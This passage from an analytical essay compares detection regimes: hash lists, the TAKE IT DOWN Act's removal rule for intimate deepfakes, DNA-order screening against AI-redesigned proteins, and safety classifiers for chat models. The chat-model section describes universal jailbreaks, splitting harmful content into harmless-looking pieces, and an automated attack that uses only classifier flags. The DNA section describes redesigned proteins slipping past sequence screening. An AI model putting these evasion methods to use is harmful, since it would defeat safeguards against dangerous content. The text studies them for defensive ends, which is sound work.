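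On this evidence, the argument against hash lists holds for newly generated images but not for the recirculation of existing ones, which the lists were built to stop and which still causes much of the harm to victims.

### Intimate deepfakes and the 48-hour rule

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including "digital forgeries". Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

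For victims, the law improves on section 512 because it sets a fixed deadline, where section 512 says "expeditiously", and doesn't require them to report every duplicate. But the platform's duty to find duplicates covers only identical copies, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, says it is unclear what "reasonable efforts" to find them means. A platform that searches only for exact matches would miss a cropped copy, which a perceptual hash might catch.

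The FTC encourages platforms to hash images they have removed, so the same content doesn't reappear, and to share the hashes. Hashes of adults' images go to StopNCII.org, which lets platforms block an image without viewing it. The service was protecting two million images by November 2025, 97% more than a year before, and had supported over 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

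A shared list is probably most useful against someone who posts the same picture on several sites without disguising it. It is much less useful against a harasser with a "nudify" tool, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. After each removal, the harasser can make a new image from another photograph, and the victim has to find and report that one too. The list also can't include images the victim doesn't know about.

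Reports from children suggest the problem is growing. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures include other kinds of image editing, and the children may not always know how an image was made.

The line between lawful and unlawful images is less clear here than for child abuse images, because an image does not show whether an adult consented to its publication. A request needs only a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent. The act has no counter-notice procedure like section 512's, so uploaders of lawful pictures have less protection than under copyright law, although a delay of even a few days could harm a real victim much more than it would harm a record company. As with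 copyright notices, the platform usually risks more by ignoring a valid request than by obeying a false one, and better image matching would not change that.

Enforcement has gone beyond individual images. In May, the FTC (2026) warned a dozen companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to lack the required removal process. It had sent reminders to major platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X the week before. In June, the US Justice Department seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC also asks victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. These measures target the companies that make or host the images, so they can work even when a new image matches nothing on a list.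 But a seized site may reopen under another name or in another country.

### DNA orders

Many companies that sell custom DNA to laboratories check orders against the sequences of controlled pathogens and toxins. Like image search, this screening looks for near-duplicates, and AI protein-design tools make it harder in the same way that regenerating an image makes image search harder. The tools can change a protein's sequence substantially, and the new version may still do the same thing.

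*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues, tested whether screening software would detect such redesigns. Thousands of variants went undetected. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on updates. An earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated tools detected on average 97% of the redesigned sequences more likely to have kept their function.

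That "more likely" comes from computer predictions rather than laboratory tests, so some of the 97% may be harmless, and some variants that the predictions dismissed may work. The 97% is also an average over tools and over variants that the researchers produced. Like DualShield's results, it depends on how good the test attacks were, and someone who designed variants specifically to get past the updated software might succeed more often.

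Still, this case is more favourable to defenders than the copyright record. The researchers found the weakness themselves and distributed updates during the project, without waiting for someone to exploit it. The industry is small enough for this to work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and from several developers of screening tools. Pictures are hosted on too many websites for a comparable group to update them all.

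Retrying is also harder, because a customer has to pay for an order and give a delivery address, and the company can ask what the DNA is for before shipping it. Wherever the design software runs, the DNA still has to be made, and a monitor can screen orders at that step. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could remove that advantage unless they screen orders too. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free screening designed to work on such machines. The paper predicts that DNA screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of wide reach for perhaps many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken the screening.

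*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening proteins by function instead of by sequence similarity. The number of possible sequences is vast, but a working protein has to satisfy physical and chemical constraints that software could learn. The paper suggests starting with toxins, the easiest targets, before moving to more complex functions.

An evader can change anything that doesn't affect the result, so a detector should measure what the evader has to keep. Perceptual hashes do this fairly well for pirated films, which have to keep their look and sound, but sequence matching measures a dangerous protein's function only indirectly. A detector that measured function would be harder to evade, but it would have to predict function accurately enough to avoid blocking ordinary research, and nobody has yet shown that one can.

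Even a very good screen faces the stricter standard here, because one dangerous order that gets through could matter more than thousands that are blocked. But the buyer would still have a great deal of difficult work to do after receiving the order, so screening can reduce the risk substantially without being perfect.

### Dangerous requests to chat models

A filter cannot check a chat model's outputs against a list of forbidden ones, because the same dangerous information can take endless forms. AI companies instead train classifiers to recognise it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system. The company wrote rules in ordinary language describing permitted and forbidden content, used a model to generate training examples from them, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial prompts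 designed to defeat safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%.

Testing with artificial prompts is a poor substitute for testing against people who adapt. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of a demonstration version, and one did so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different forbidden questions. The participants in the challenge spent thousands of hours on it between them, but once somebody has found such a method, anyone they share it with can use it until the company notices.

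The next version provides more direct evidence about monitoring outputs alone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that judging outputs in isolation had left weaknesses, including against users who disguised harmful content or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The remedy was to give the monitor more information than the output contains. The new classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and the system also uses signals from inside the model, which no outside monitor has. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's experience thus supports the conclusion of the carry-over argument.

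An attacker who can retry without penalty can defeat even a strong classifier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that uses only one piece of information, whether the classifier flagged each attempt. It succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and against the one that checked prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5. Developing the attack set off many flags, and the researchers recommend monitoring requests in batches. A company that counts flags can easily notice an account that triggers hundreds in an afternoon, and suspending it early may stop the attack before it works.

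All these figures come from specific versions of specific systems. Rando and colleagues warn that companies update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders often cannot repeat a test or tell whether a weakness remains. They also note that people still find better attacks than automated methods do, which makes it hard for developers to establish how a system would fare against the best attacker. Boundary Point Jailbreaking may be an early sign that this is changing. A low attack success rate in a company's own test is therefore weaker evidence than a known error rate, such as the one a random canary provides.

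Blurred boundaries are also a serious problem in biology. The same knowledge may help one person make a pathogen more dangerous and another make a vaccine, and it is rarely clear from an answer which of them asked for it. A company can verify that a user works at a research institute and relax its filter for that account. For anonymous users, it must either refuse some legitimate scientists or answer some dangerous requests.

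### Which causes are present where

Intimate deepfakes are the most similar to copyright, because all four causes are substantially present. DNA orders are the least similar, mainly because a customer has to go through a company to get the product. For child abuse images and chat models, the similarity depends largely on whether the person uses a monitored service or runs a model privately. The entries for free retries assume that services enforce their own rules.

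| Case | Incomplete reference list | Blurred boundaries | Free retries | Models outside the monitor's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Yes: no complete register of works exists | Severe: parody, style and licences | Largely, though strikes can close an account | Yes |
| Child abuse images | Yes for new images, much less for known ones | Slight: mainly the age of older teenagers | Free on a private computer, risky when uploading | Yes |
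| Intimate deepfakes | Yes: lists depend on victims' reports | Moderate: consent is not visible | Largely: a new image needs a new report | Yes: nudify tools and private models |
| DNA orders | Partly: redesigned proteins can differ from listed ones | Moderate: function is hard to predict | No: orders cost money and identify a customer | Design tools yes, most DNA production no |
| Dangerous chat requests | No usable list, so classifiers replace it | Severe: the same facts have lawful uses | Limited if the company links requests and suspends accounts | Yes for open-weight models |
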